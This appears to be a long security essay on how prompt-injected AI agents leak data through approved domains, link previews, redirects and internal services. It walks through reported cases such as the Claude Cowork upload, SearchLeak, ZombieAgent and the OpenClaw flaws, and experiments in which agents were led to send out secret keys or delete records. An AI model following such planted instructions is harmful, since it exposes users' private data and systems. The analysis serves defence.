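Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), came out on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw by then, and recorded no exploitation. The advisory doesn't describe the fix. It rates the flaw critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where "critical" starts at 9.0. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

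The critical label is Microsoft's own rating and does not follow from the CVSS score, which is calculated from answers to a short set of questions about the flaw. Microsoft's score is 6.5 rather than 7.5 because Microsoft answered that the victim has to do something for the attack to work. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+1* (2026) lists the answers that produce 7.5, and they differ from Microsoft's only on that question.

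For a flaw that exposes data but cannot alter or destroy it, and with the other answers as both sides gave them, the formula is

score = 3.595 + (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *u*)

The 3.595 represents the harm. The numbers in brackets represent how easy the attack is, given that the attacker can work over the internet and needs no special conditions or account. The value of *u* is 0.62 if the victim has to act and 0.85 otherwise. The formula gives 6.43 if the victim has to act and 7.48 if not, and the system rounds each up to the next tenth.

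Microsoft's score fits these rules better, because Varonis itself says that the victim has to click a link. But the click may offer less protection than the lower score implies. Tools that screen links for fraud rely partly on the domain name, so they were unlikely to flag this link, which pointed to a real Microsoft domain. SearchLeak exploited those tools' trust in Microsoft's domain as well as Copilot's trust in Bing.

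### One domain can serve every customer

Anthropic's API lets other software use its models and store files with the company. All customers send their requests to the same domain, and each request includes a key that identifies the account it belongs to. An allowlist that contains this domain therefore permits requests to any customer's account.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could lead Claude to upload private data to someone else's account. He reported this to Anthropic on 25 October 2025 and described it in *Claude Pirate*, on his blog Embrace The Red. Claude could run code in an isolated environment with limited internet access. The name of the default setting, "Package managers only", suggests that Claude could use the network only to download software, but the setting's short list of approved domains included Anthropic's API domain. In Rehberger's demonstration,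 Claude uploaded the user's last conversation with it, and the API would have accepted files of up to 30 megabytes.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, saying it concerned model safety and was out of scope for security reports. Rehberger disagreed because the default network settings had let the data out. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

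The flaw was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that can use a folder on the user's computer. Cowork ran code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from the rest of the real one, and the virtual machine could reach only a few approved domains. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the leak in Cowork and credited Rehberger with finding it. A document with hidden instructions led Cowork to upload a file from a folder of property records without asking the user for approval. The file contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

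PromptArmor ran that demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test with a different document, the more resistant Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route. Anthropic had warned users to watch for suspicious actions and keep sensitive files away from Cowork. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to organise their desktops with it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and planned an update to the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

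Anthropic could not take its own domain off the list, because Cowork doesn't work without it. The fix, which Anthropic described on 25 May 2026, adds a check on the account. The virtual machine now contains a proxy, a program that inspects requests and passes them on. The proxy accepts a request to the API only if it carries the token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects a stranger's key. It also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

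The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't detect that a request with a stranger's key came from someone else's computer. The request looks like an ordinary one from that stranger. Rehberger had suggested much the same fix seven months earlier, writing that the environment should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic's explanation of the failure is a little inconsistent, since it writes both that "the sandbox worked perfectly" and that its custom proxy was the piece that failed. The original proxy compared each destination with a list, as its developers had intended. As with Hardy's compiler, the problem was a permission that allowed more than the people who granted it had in mind. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web,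 Code, and Cowork* (2026) draws the same lesson, that approving a domain gives access to every function anyone can reach through it. An entry is therefore much broader than one of Hardy's capabilities, which gave access to a single file.

Anthropic also argues that its defences in the model could not have helped, because there was nothing unusual to detect. But Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts and seemed to treat an account key in the middle of a document as suspicious, and he took some time to find a version that worked reliably. So the model offered some protection, but a persistent attacker could get past it.

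### Registries, document hosts and wildcards

Anthropic controlled both ends of the connection in Cowork and could identify the right account. But most companies that write allowlists approve services they don't own. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (May 2026) reviews the domains that companies often approve for agents that write and run code.

An agent may need npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, to build a program. Anyone with a free account can also publish packages there, so a company that approves npm for downloads has approved a place where its agent could post private data. GitHub has the same problem, and a stranger's files there may also contain more instructions for the agent. Companies that use Google's office software often approve the domain that hosts their documents. The same domain hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and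 collect what others submit.

PromptArmor's remaining example concerns wildcards, which are entries that approve every domain name with a particular ending. Amazon and Microsoft rent out storage and computers, and give each customer a name under a shared parent domain. A developer whose agent needs one storage area might approve the whole parent domain to save trouble. But an attacker can also become a customer, and the list would then approve the attacker's name too.

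PromptArmor sells companies a service that monitors for security problems in the AI products they buy, so it benefits if allowlists look dangerous. But its factual claims are easy to check, since npm and GitHub openly invite people to publish. The review is not a list of incidents, and it gives no count of the agents that have leaked data in these ways.

It advises approving as little as the agent's work requires and using exact names instead of wildcards. It also suggests asking whether an outsider could supply the account that receives an upload, a question Cowork's original list did not address. Exact names work well for the cloud services, because each customer's storage area has its own name. They don't help with npm or GitHub, where the company's material shares a domain with everybody else's. An agent that could not reach GitHub would be much less useful to a programmer. Embrace The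 Red had warned in October that other domains on Claude's default list might allow similar leaks, and npm and GitHub were among the services the setting was meant to permit.

### An approved address can redirect elsewhere

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which is an instruction to go to a different address. Websites use redirects to handle moved pages, sign people in and count clicks on links. If a program checks only the first address, an approved domain can redirect it to an unapproved one, which then receives any data contained in the new address.

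Browsers already deal with part of this by checking the domain again after each redirect when they enforce a content security policy. An agent's tool for fetching pages is separate software, so its developers have to build in that check themselves. Redirects are one reason OpenAI checks exact addresses instead of relying on a list of trusted sites.

None of the leaks in Copilot, Agentforce or Claude depended on a redirect, although EchoLeak and SearchLeak had a similar result. In both, a request to an approved domain caused Microsoft's servers to send another request to a stranger's server. A browser can refuse to follow a redirect, but it had no chance to check this second request.

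### Names, accounts and data

Trust in a domain depends on who owns the name, who supplies what is there and whether the sender meant the request. The injected instructions had already broken the link between the user and the request in every case. The approved name was supposed to limit the damage, and it failed for different reasons:

| Case | What was wrong with trusting the name | Owner of the approved name | Where the data could go |
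|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | The intended party had lost it | Anyone who bought it | A server at that name |
| Claude Cowork | Other people had accounts there | Anthropic | A stranger's Anthropic account |
| EchoLeak | Its server sent requests that its owner had not intended | Microsoft | A stranger's server, through Teams |
| SearchLeak | Its server sent requests that its owner had not intended | Microsoft | A stranger's server, through Bing |

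Only ForcedLeak involved a listed domain with the wrong owner. An ownership audit of the other lists would have found no problem, because Microsoft and Anthropic each owned the domains on their own lists. In Cowork, a proper upload and a leak could send the same file to the same address. They differed in whose account received the file and whether that person was entitled to it, and a list of domains cannot record either.

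## What should be checked besides the domain name?

A list of approved domains is still worth having, because an attacker whose text misleads an agent must also find an approved service that will pass the data on or hold it for them. Without the list, they could have the data sent to any server, including their own. The leaks in Copilot, Agentforce and Cowork all needed such a weakness, and researchers had to search for it. PromptArmor, which warns against several commonly approved domains, still calls the allowlist the main defence against agents being tricked into sending data out.

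A list also works when the model has been fooled, as Anthropic concluded from its exercise with the cloud credentials. In *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026), four researchers at eBay measured how much this matters. They built an assistant on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download, gave it a tool for making web requests, and put a made-up secret key in its input. In each run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The software automatically fetched the page's title, description and text, which contained an instruction to send the key to another server, and added them to the model's input.

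The researchers counted an attack as successful only if that server received a request, which happened in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). The server received nothing in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user saw an innocent answer, so a safety test that checked only the answer would have missed them.

They then tried several defences, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Request got out |
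|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Telling the model never to follow instructions in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

The page fooled the model every time, but the allowlist stopped the key from being sent out. This result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers used a receiving domain that no sensible allowlist would include. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a compromised legitimate site or a redirect instead.

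The test probably overstates how often the other defences would fail in current products, because the model was small and the researchers deliberately set up the test in the attacker's favour. They argue that stronger models might do worse because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. But in the October tests by Guo and colleagues, the newest models followed almost no planted instructions. The list is needed less often with a better model, but it works the same way however often the model fails.

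Lan and colleagues also tested two filters that inspect an address for suspicious words or random-looking strings. No data got past either filter, but the agent tried to send data in only 23.3% of runs with one and in none with the other. A filter that acts after the model has written its request shouldn't change how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when something is monitoring for them, but that would require the model to have information about the filter. These results are therefore weak evidence for inspecting content.

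### Checking the whole address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published on 28 January, describes a rule that covers the whole address:

1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to anyone's conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
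3. If the address is there, the agent can fetch it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and leaves the decision to her.

Checking whether a crawler has already seen an address helps because an address that was public independently of any conversation is unlikely to contain one user's private data. If injected text leads a model to compose an address that includes the subject line of the user's latest email, the crawler will almost certainly never have seen it. The check works regardless of who owns the domain. OpenAI objected to a list of trusted sites because of redirects and because people browse too widely for a strict list.

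OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself. The page may still contain false information or instructions that mislead the agent. The rule also doesn't cover data that an agent sends in an email or types into a form.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger says he reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December without explaining how it decided which addresses were safe, and he later found ways around it. He calls the newer rule a significant improvement, though small amounts of information can still leak, as OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges. As he understands it, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat once the user has typed it.

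An earlier rule had stopped ChatGPT from altering links it was given, so that it couldn't add private data to them. On 8 January 2026, the security company Radware (2026) announced a flaw called ZombieAgent. According to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, the data got out without ChatGPT breaking that rule. One email could lead ChatGPT to send out mailbox data during a routine task such as summarising the inbox. An attacker could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that the leak continued in later conversations.

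Radware reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. SecurityWeek doesn't describe the fix, and OpenAI's January post doesn't mention ZombieAgent. The public-address rule is stricter about links in a stranger's email, because the crawler must have found the same address independently. But Rehberger dates the newer checks to around August 2025, so some may already have been in place when Radware got its results.

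### Checking every component that fetches

An address check covers only the requests that pass through it. ZombieAgent ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, so a victim's employer would have found no trace of it in its own firewall or logs, however good its egress rules were.

Messaging apps cause a similar problem. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app usually fetches the page to show a title and a small picture. This was mostly harmless when people wrote the messages, but injected text may lead an agent to post a link with private data in the address. The app then sends that data to the site's owner before anyone clicks. A check inside the agent's fetching tool never runs, because the agent only wrote a message. EchoLeak also relied on the preview service in Teams.

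Willison (2024) warned in August 2024 that Slack had this problem, and passed on Rehberger's advice that software posting there can ask Slack not to preview its links. Not all developers followed this advice. PromptArmor found in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that OpenClaw, an agent that people often talk to through such apps, was exposed by default when used with Telegram. OpenClaw has a setting that turns the previews off. PromptArmor would also like messaging companies to let people disable previews for individual chats or channels, since only those companies control what their apps fetch.

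The same gap can exist between one company's products. OpenAI's first check was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps. Rehberger expects such omissions to remain a risk because a developer building a new feature may not know the check exists.

### One request, three checks

Suppose the employee asks her assistant when an order will arrive. The supplier has emailed her an order number, and its website has a delivery page for each order. The assistant builds the page's address from the supplier's domain, the path to the delivery pages and the order number, then requests it. The request is harmless and she wants the answer.

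A domain check allows the request because the supplier's domain is on the list. It doesn't cover the rest of the address, so it would also allow a request with a line from the payroll file in place of the order number.

An exact-address check looks up the whole address in the crawler's records. The page for her order was never public, so the records don't include it, and the software warns her or sends the assistant elsewhere. This is a false alarm, because the supplier issued the number. The check would have allowed the supplier's general delivery page, but that page doesn't show when her order will come.

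A simple check of the data in a request searches for patterns typical of passwords and access keys. An order number matches none of these patterns, so the check lets it through, but it would let a confidential price through for the same reason. Checking each request separately can also miss data sent in pieces across several requests. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7% of runs when the agent sent it whole, and in 26.3% of runs when the agent sent it in pieces.

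A better reason to allow the request is that the number came from the supplier and is going back to the supplier. A fuller data check would allow it on that basis, but the software would have to keep a record of where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, even after the model has processed it, which is a harder problem.

| Check | What it compares | Decision on this request | What it leaves out |
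|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The site's name with a list | Allow | Everything after the name |
| Exact address | The whole address with public records | Warn or refuse | Whether the supplier may have the number |
| Data, by pattern | The contents with known kinds of secret | Allow | Private data that looks ordinary |
| Data, by source and reader | Where the number came from with where it is going | Allow | Whether the employee wanted the request |

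None of these checks can establish that the employee wanted the page, but if the request gives the supplier no new information, a mistake about her intent does her very little harm.

### Listing what is forbidden

Some agents use a denylist, which names what is forbidden and leaves the rest to other rules or a person. Denylists are often used to restrict the commands that coding agents run on a programmer's computer. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 denylists from projects on GitHub. They worked out what each list was meant to prevent, had an AI model propose other commands with the same effect, and ran those commands in an isolated environment to see whether they worked.

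Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to prevent something they were meant to prevent. On average, each list was missing about 217 commands. Some list writers overlooked less familiar commands, and others left out versatile ones that programmers need for ordinary work. A list that Anthropic maintains for one mode of Claude Code also had a gap, which Chen and Lin reported to the company.

The study covered commands that act on files, so its percentages don't apply to websites. A denylist of domains should be even harder to complete, because anyone can register a new domain in minutes. When an allowlist omits something the agent needs, the work stops and somebody complains, but nobody notices that a denylist has omitted something dangerous until an attacker uses it. That is a good reason to prefer allowlists, though an allowlist entry that permits too much also goes unnoticed until an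 attacker uses it.

### Approving the thing instead of its name

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, October 2026) traced many of the known attacks on coding agents to checks that approve a name, which then leads to something else. For example, a file in a project folder may be a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. In one case disclosed in July, six coding assistants wrote to a file in the user's home directory through such a link, and the approval dialogs showed only the link's name. Similarly, in the Cowork leak, the name was Anthropic's domain, and it led to a stranger's account.

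Commey built a prototype called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), which ties each permission to an object, the actual file, program or server that a request will reach. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what software can touch, and can act only by sending requests to a separate program called a broker. The broker works out which object the request leads to, applies the rules to that object, and checks that it is still the same object when carrying out the request. The broker follows a redirect to another server only if the agent could have gone there directly without approval.

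When a request needs a person's approval, the broker shows them the real file or server, whatever name the agent used. The approval works once and expires after ten minutes. It also lapses if the agent changes the request or the file behind the name changes.

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, including reconstructions of ten disclosed incidents. With an allowlist of tools, 66 succeeded. Adding a command sandbox like those in current products reduced this to 56. With ZTAC, two succeeded and 14 were held for a person to review. Both successful attacks sent a secret, in altered form, to a server that the agent had permission to use, so even ZTAC doesn't stop every leak to an approved destination.

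ZTAC also interfered with ordinary work, completing 43 of 46 harmless operations and four of seven longer workflows, while the simpler systems completed them all. Commey designed both the defence and the attacks, and chose attacks that exploit the weakness ZTAC addresses, so the gap between two and 56 probably overstates its general advantage. I find the faults in the prototype itself more persuasive.

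Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building and testing it. Seven were cases of confusing a name with an object, the mistake ZTAC was meant to prevent.

### What coding agents allow by default

Claude Code has a sandbox for the commands it runs, but it is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. When the sandbox is first turned on, the list of approved domains is empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user the first time a command needs a new one. The user can approve the domain for the session or save the approval for later. Administrators can make the sandbox refuse unlisted domains without asking.

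A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the list. By default, it checks only the hostname and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it performs only the first check in the delivery example. Anthropic lets customers adapt the proxy to apply their own rules. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules, so restricting one doesn't restrict the other. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

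Sandboxed commands can also read most of the computer by default, including files that hold passwords and keys. Users can block access to those files or, in some set-ups, give commands a placeholder instead of the real key. The proxy inserts the real key only into requests to approved hosts, which requires an experimental setting that lets it decrypt traffic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter.

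OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has network controls, which PromptArmor described in May 2026. The version that runs on a programmer's own computer reads rules for each domain from a settings file. The cloud version has a switch for internet access and a domain list that applies when access is on. Commey's comparison sandbox, modelled on those of Claude Code and Codex, gave commands no network access at all. That is stricter than Claude Code with its default settings or a sandbox whose user has been saving approvals for months.

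### When people click through warnings

Most of these systems ask a person when their rules don't determine whether an action is allowed. OpenAI worries that frequent false alarms teach people to click through without thinking, and Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for using a sandbox. Chen and Lin cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of requests to run commands, and conclude that asking the user is now largely the same as allowing the command.

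The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that. If one request in a thousand is malicious, a perfectly careful person approves 99.9% of all requests. The overall rate doesn't measure how many of the malicious requests people approve, which is the number that matters.

ZTAC prompted the user for approval eight times in 46 operations. At that rate, an agent that performs 500 operations a day would generate about 87 requests. If one request in a thousand were malicious, the user would see one about every 11 or 12 days, after roughly a thousand harmless ones. The user might not recognise it, because people usually can't tell whether a technical-sounding request is legitimate, as Lan and colleagues point out.

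When Commey removed the approval step from ZTAC, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest increase from removing any single defence. A user who approved everything would probably lose much of that protection. Commey didn't test how well real people review requests.

Software can avoid asking the user many of these questions. OpenAI's software can send the agent to another website without involving the user, and Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking because the sandbox limits the harm they can do. The remaining questions should be ones the user can answer. The employee knows whether she asked for a delivery date and whether the order number came from the supplier, but she is much less likely to know whether a program needs to contact a server she has never heard of.

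## Why is coming from inside the network no proof that a request is legitimate?

Teams and Bing let data out because each would send a request to a stranger's server. A server that makes requests for other people can also send them inward, to machines on its own network. Exploiting this is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), which *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) defines as getting a server to send requests to places that it can reach but the attacker normally can't.

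Suppose a supplier's website lets customers add a logo by pasting a link to a picture, which the site's server then fetches. If a visitor pastes the address of a machine on the supplier's private network, a carelessly written server will fetch from that address and may show the visitor the reply. This can happen even when the firewall works as intended, because the visitor never connects to the private machine directly. The request comes from the site's server, and the private machine accepts it because it comes from inside the network.

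### Why internal services often skip the login

Every program that logs in needs a password or key, which somebody must create, store safely and replace from time to time. This work can seem pointless if only the company's own machines can reach a service. Services that listen only on loopback (also called localhost), the address a computer uses to reach itself, seem even safer because no other machine can connect to them.

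Cloud companies had a better reason for relying on location. A newly started cloud server has no credentials, so it can't log in anywhere to get some. Providers solve this with a metadata service, which gives each server information about itself, including temporary keys. The service identifies each server by where its request comes from.

In 2019, a former Amazon employee used SSRF to copy data about roughly 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank that kept records in Amazon's cloud. She sent requests through the bank's misconfigured web firewall to the metadata service, which returned the firewall's own keys. Those keys gave access to far more of the bank's storage than a firewall needs. Later that year, Amazon introduced a version of the metadata service that requires a session token. Getting the token takes a kind of request that an attacker usually cannot send through SSRF.

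The metadata service correctly identified the machine that sent the request, but it could not detect that someone outside the bank had initiated it.

### How an agent recreates the problem

When a company runs an employee's assistant on its own server, it puts a program inside the network that makes requests based on the text it reads. In ordinary server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker has to find a feature that fetches addresses and learn how its requests are formatted. Lan and colleagues argue that an agent is a more powerful relay because an attacker can describe a goal in plain language and let the model choose the tool and fill in the details. This is plausible, but their experiment sent data outward and did not compare agents with older kinds of server.

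An agent also has one advantage over the picture-fetching server, since its model may refuse a request. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (August 2026) measured how often models refuse. They built TicketOracle, a small website with a database of concerts, ticket prices and reviews, and an assistant that answers questions about them. The assistant had one tool, which fetched any address the model supplied and returned the beginning of the reply. An administrative service on the same server could show user records and delete users or events. It listened only on loopback, so the assistant could reach it but visitors couldn't.

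The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, with ten trials for each scenario. In four scenarios, the attacker typed a request into the chat to check whether a service was running, read the user records, delete a record, or trigger an action that returned no visible reply. In the fifth, the attacker planted an instruction in a concert review, and an ordinary user later asked about that concert. The researchers ran all five scenarios on an unprotected version of the site and also ran the fifth on a protected version.

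| Model | Detect a service | Read user records | Delete a record | Act with no visible reply | Planted review, protected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

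Each figure is the number of successful attacks out of ten. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, but the other five models each deleted a record in every trial. One of those five, GPT-oss, never revealed the user records, so it would have passed a test that checked only for leaks of personal data.

Ten out of ten is weak evidence here because the researchers ran all ten trials of a scenario in one conversation, so a model that had complied once could see its earlier answer when the next request came. Earlier refusals probably made later ones more likely too, since Claude's grew shorter and firmer as the conversation went on. The attacker also supplied the internal address every time, so the experiment measured whether a model would pass on a request. It didn't test Lan and colleagues' suggestion that a model would work out the address from a vague description.

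### A list in the prompt and a list in the network

For the protected version, the researchers added a list of permitted addresses and events to the assistant's instructions and told the model to refuse anything else. Every model then refused every request typed into the chat. However, the planted review, which falsely stated that the list now included the administrative service, still worked against Llama in all ten trials.

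On the unprotected site, a planted review succeeded six times against Llama and five times against GPT-oss. The protected version stopped the attack on GPT-oss, while successes against Llama rose to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the protection made Llama more vulnerable. But they had also added the false notice to the review, so the increase may be due to a stronger attack.

The list was part of the prompt, in the same sequence of text as the review, and the model had to apply it, so they are wrong to write that it catches a forbidden address before the model's reasoning can act on it. A developer who wanted to extend the list would also have done it by adding text, so a false notice can look much like a true one.

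A rule enforced outside the model isn't part of that text, so no review can contradict it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend such a rule but did not test one. The best evidence that it would work comes from Lan and colleagues' experiment, in which an allowlist stopped every request.

A firewall at the edge of the company's network would not have blocked the assistant's requests to the administrative service, because a request from a computer to itself never crosses the network. The check has to run on the same machine or in the fetching tool, or the company has to move the agent to a separate machine. TicketOracle also could not simply ban all internal addresses, because its legitimate concert data came from an address on the private network. Its rule needed to permit requests to that one service and refuse requests to any other internal address.

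Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian emphasize checks in the application's own code most. The model would supply only a concert's identifier, and the application would build the address. This thoroughly fixes the problem for an assistant that looks up concerts, but it doesn't suit one that has to browse. A browsing assistant needs a check on the machine each request will reach after any redirects, because a public domain name can lead to an internal machine.

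They also recommend that administrative services require a login even from callers inside the network, as zero trust does. That would have protected TicketOracle's user records, since the assistant didn't need them and so wouldn't have had a login. It would protect the employee's wiki less, because her assistant is supposed to read the wiki and so would have a login.

### Tools that don't check for internal addresses

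TicketOracle was built to be vulnerable, but researchers have found the same omission in software that people use. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a case in Aider, a popular coding agent. Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a page, but its fetching code did not check whether the address was internal. In the test, a project's documentation presented a cloud metadata service as a source of technical documentation, and Aider requested it once the user confirmed. Confirmation gives little protection unless the user recognises the address, and many programmers wouldn't.

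*ToFu* (2026) reports a similar flaw in a tool that takes screenshots of web pages for agents. The tool would also open services on its own machine and the private network, as well as files on the server, and return pictures of them. Ordinary tests missed the flaw because the tool received a valid address and returned a picture. The testing software found it only when it applied an extra rule that a screenshot tool should reject addresses pointing to internal services or server files.

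### Services that trusted any local connection

Trusting loopback connections is riskier on a laptop than on a server, because a laptop has a web browser that runs code from the sites its user visits. That code can make the browser send requests to other programs on the laptop. Those requests arrive as local connections, even though a stranger wrote the code that caused them.

Anthropic's MCP Inspector had this problem. Developers use it to test software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and were downloading it more than 38,000 times a week. It includes a proxy that can start programs on the developer's computer. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), a copy of the official advisory, versions before 0.14.1 did not authenticate requests to that proxy. Tenable, a security company whose researcher is credited in the advisory, says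 that visiting a malicious website was enough for an attacker to take over the developer's machine.

Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596* dates the first report of the flaw to 26 March 2025 and a second, independent one by Oligo Security to 18 April. The maintainers released a fix on 13 June (The Hacker News, 2025). The new version generates a session token when it starts and requires that token with every request. It also checks the request's origin (the scheme, host name and port of the site it came from) and rejects requests from origins that aren't on its list. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* counted 560 copies of this local tool that anyone on the internet could reach, though some may already have been fixed.

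OpenClaw, an agent that people talk to through messaging apps, had several flaws of this kind in early 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, where a program called the gateway handles logins and passes messages and commands between the agent and everything connected to it. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, 121 of them about the gateway. The count is high partly because OpenClaw had become enormously popular within weeks and many researchers were examining it.

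Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's gateway required a password but relaxed its other defences for connections from the same machine. It neither limited nor logged wrong passwords from these connections, and it approved new devices without asking the user. The developers had reason to make local connections easy, because OpenClaw's own dashboard and companion app connect that way. But the gateway treated a website open in the user's browser the same way, so a website that guessed the password could control the agent.

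OpenClaw's team fixed the flaw within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. Oasis, which sells access controls for agents, says the team rated it as high severity. GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) scores it 4.7 out of 10, or medium, and notes that the attack required both a visit to a malicious page and a successful guess. Those conditions are real, but the score is also based on there being no risk to confidential data, whereas Oasis found that an intruder could read the gateway's logs and configuration.

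Another flaw could be exploited without a browser. An optional plugin for the messaging service BlueBubbles skipped its password check for any request from the same machine, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-29613 Detail*. Many people run OpenClaw behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) explains that such a proxy typically connects to the gateway over loopback, so messages from anywhere in the world looked local. Version 2026.2.12 fixed the plugin. The gateway relied on the same assumption when it accepted user identities from a proxy. Since version 2026.5.18, OpenClaw has rejected forwarded requests from loopback unless an administrator explicitly allows them, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832*.

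An attacker can also compromise a local service through an outbound connection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's control page, which would accept the gateway's address from a link and send the user's stored access token to that address. Having the real gateway listen only on loopback did not prevent this, because the user's browser opened the connection outward. With the token, an attacker could change the agent's sandbox settings and its rules for using tools, so those limits offered little protection. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29.

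GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) covers a related flaw in which the agent's own tool call could set the address the gateway software connected to. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the software also sent its access token to that address, so text that influenced the model could influence where the token went. The repaired software uses the address in its configuration.

### Asking before a website can reach the local network

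Each of these programs needed its own fix, and every printer, router and development tool with the same weakness would need one too. Browser makers have tried to address the part of the problem that comes from websites by adding a permission called Local Network Access. It is meant to protect routers and other devices from forged requests, and to stop sites from identifying people by what is on their network (Chrome for Developers, 2025).

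MDN's *Local network access* explains that the browser sorts addresses into public ones, local ones that work only on the user's network, and loopback. The browser asks the user before a public site can contact a local or loopback address, and before a page on the local network, such as the company wiki, can contact loopback. Chrome's developers chose this prompt to replace an earlier design in which each device would have declared whether it accepted such requests.

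Chrome's developers planned the new permission for version 141 and postponed it to 142 (Thompson, *Intent to Ship*, 2025). Its first version did not cover WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages. Oasis used WebSockets against OpenClaw in February 2026, so the permission would not have stopped that attack. Chrome extended the permission to WebSockets in version 147, released on 7 April (Chrome for Developers, *Chrome 147*, 2026).

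Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual rollout of local network protection in desktop Firefox 151 to 153, and Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* confirms that version 154 covers WebSockets. The developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, had not taken a position when Thompson wrote in September 2025.

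People can answer this prompt more easily than most security questions because they expect a printer maker's website to look for a printer during setup, but don't expect a news site to. But the permission covers a whole class of addresses, so a site that may contact the printer may also contact the router. The permission doesn't cover a user opening a local page directly, or connections from a local page out to the internet, such as the one that sent out OpenClaw's token.

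The browser permission also does not apply to an agent's fetching tool, unless the tool works through a browser that enforces it. TicketOracle's assistant sent its requests from a program on the server, with no browser involved and nobody to ask for permission.

### Outsiders' text in internal stores

Suppose the employee's company fixes all of this, so that every internal service requires a proper login and her assistant can reach only the wiki, the ticket system and her calendar. The assistant may still read a stranger's instructions in those places. A customer's email becomes a ticket, an invitation from another company puts that company's text in her calendar, and a colleague pastes a supplier's installation notes into the wiki.

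The assistant in TicketOracle got the planted review from the website's own server, through a request it was supposed to make. Blocking that request would have prevented the assistant from answering questions about reviews. The enquiries in Salesforce's records were similar.

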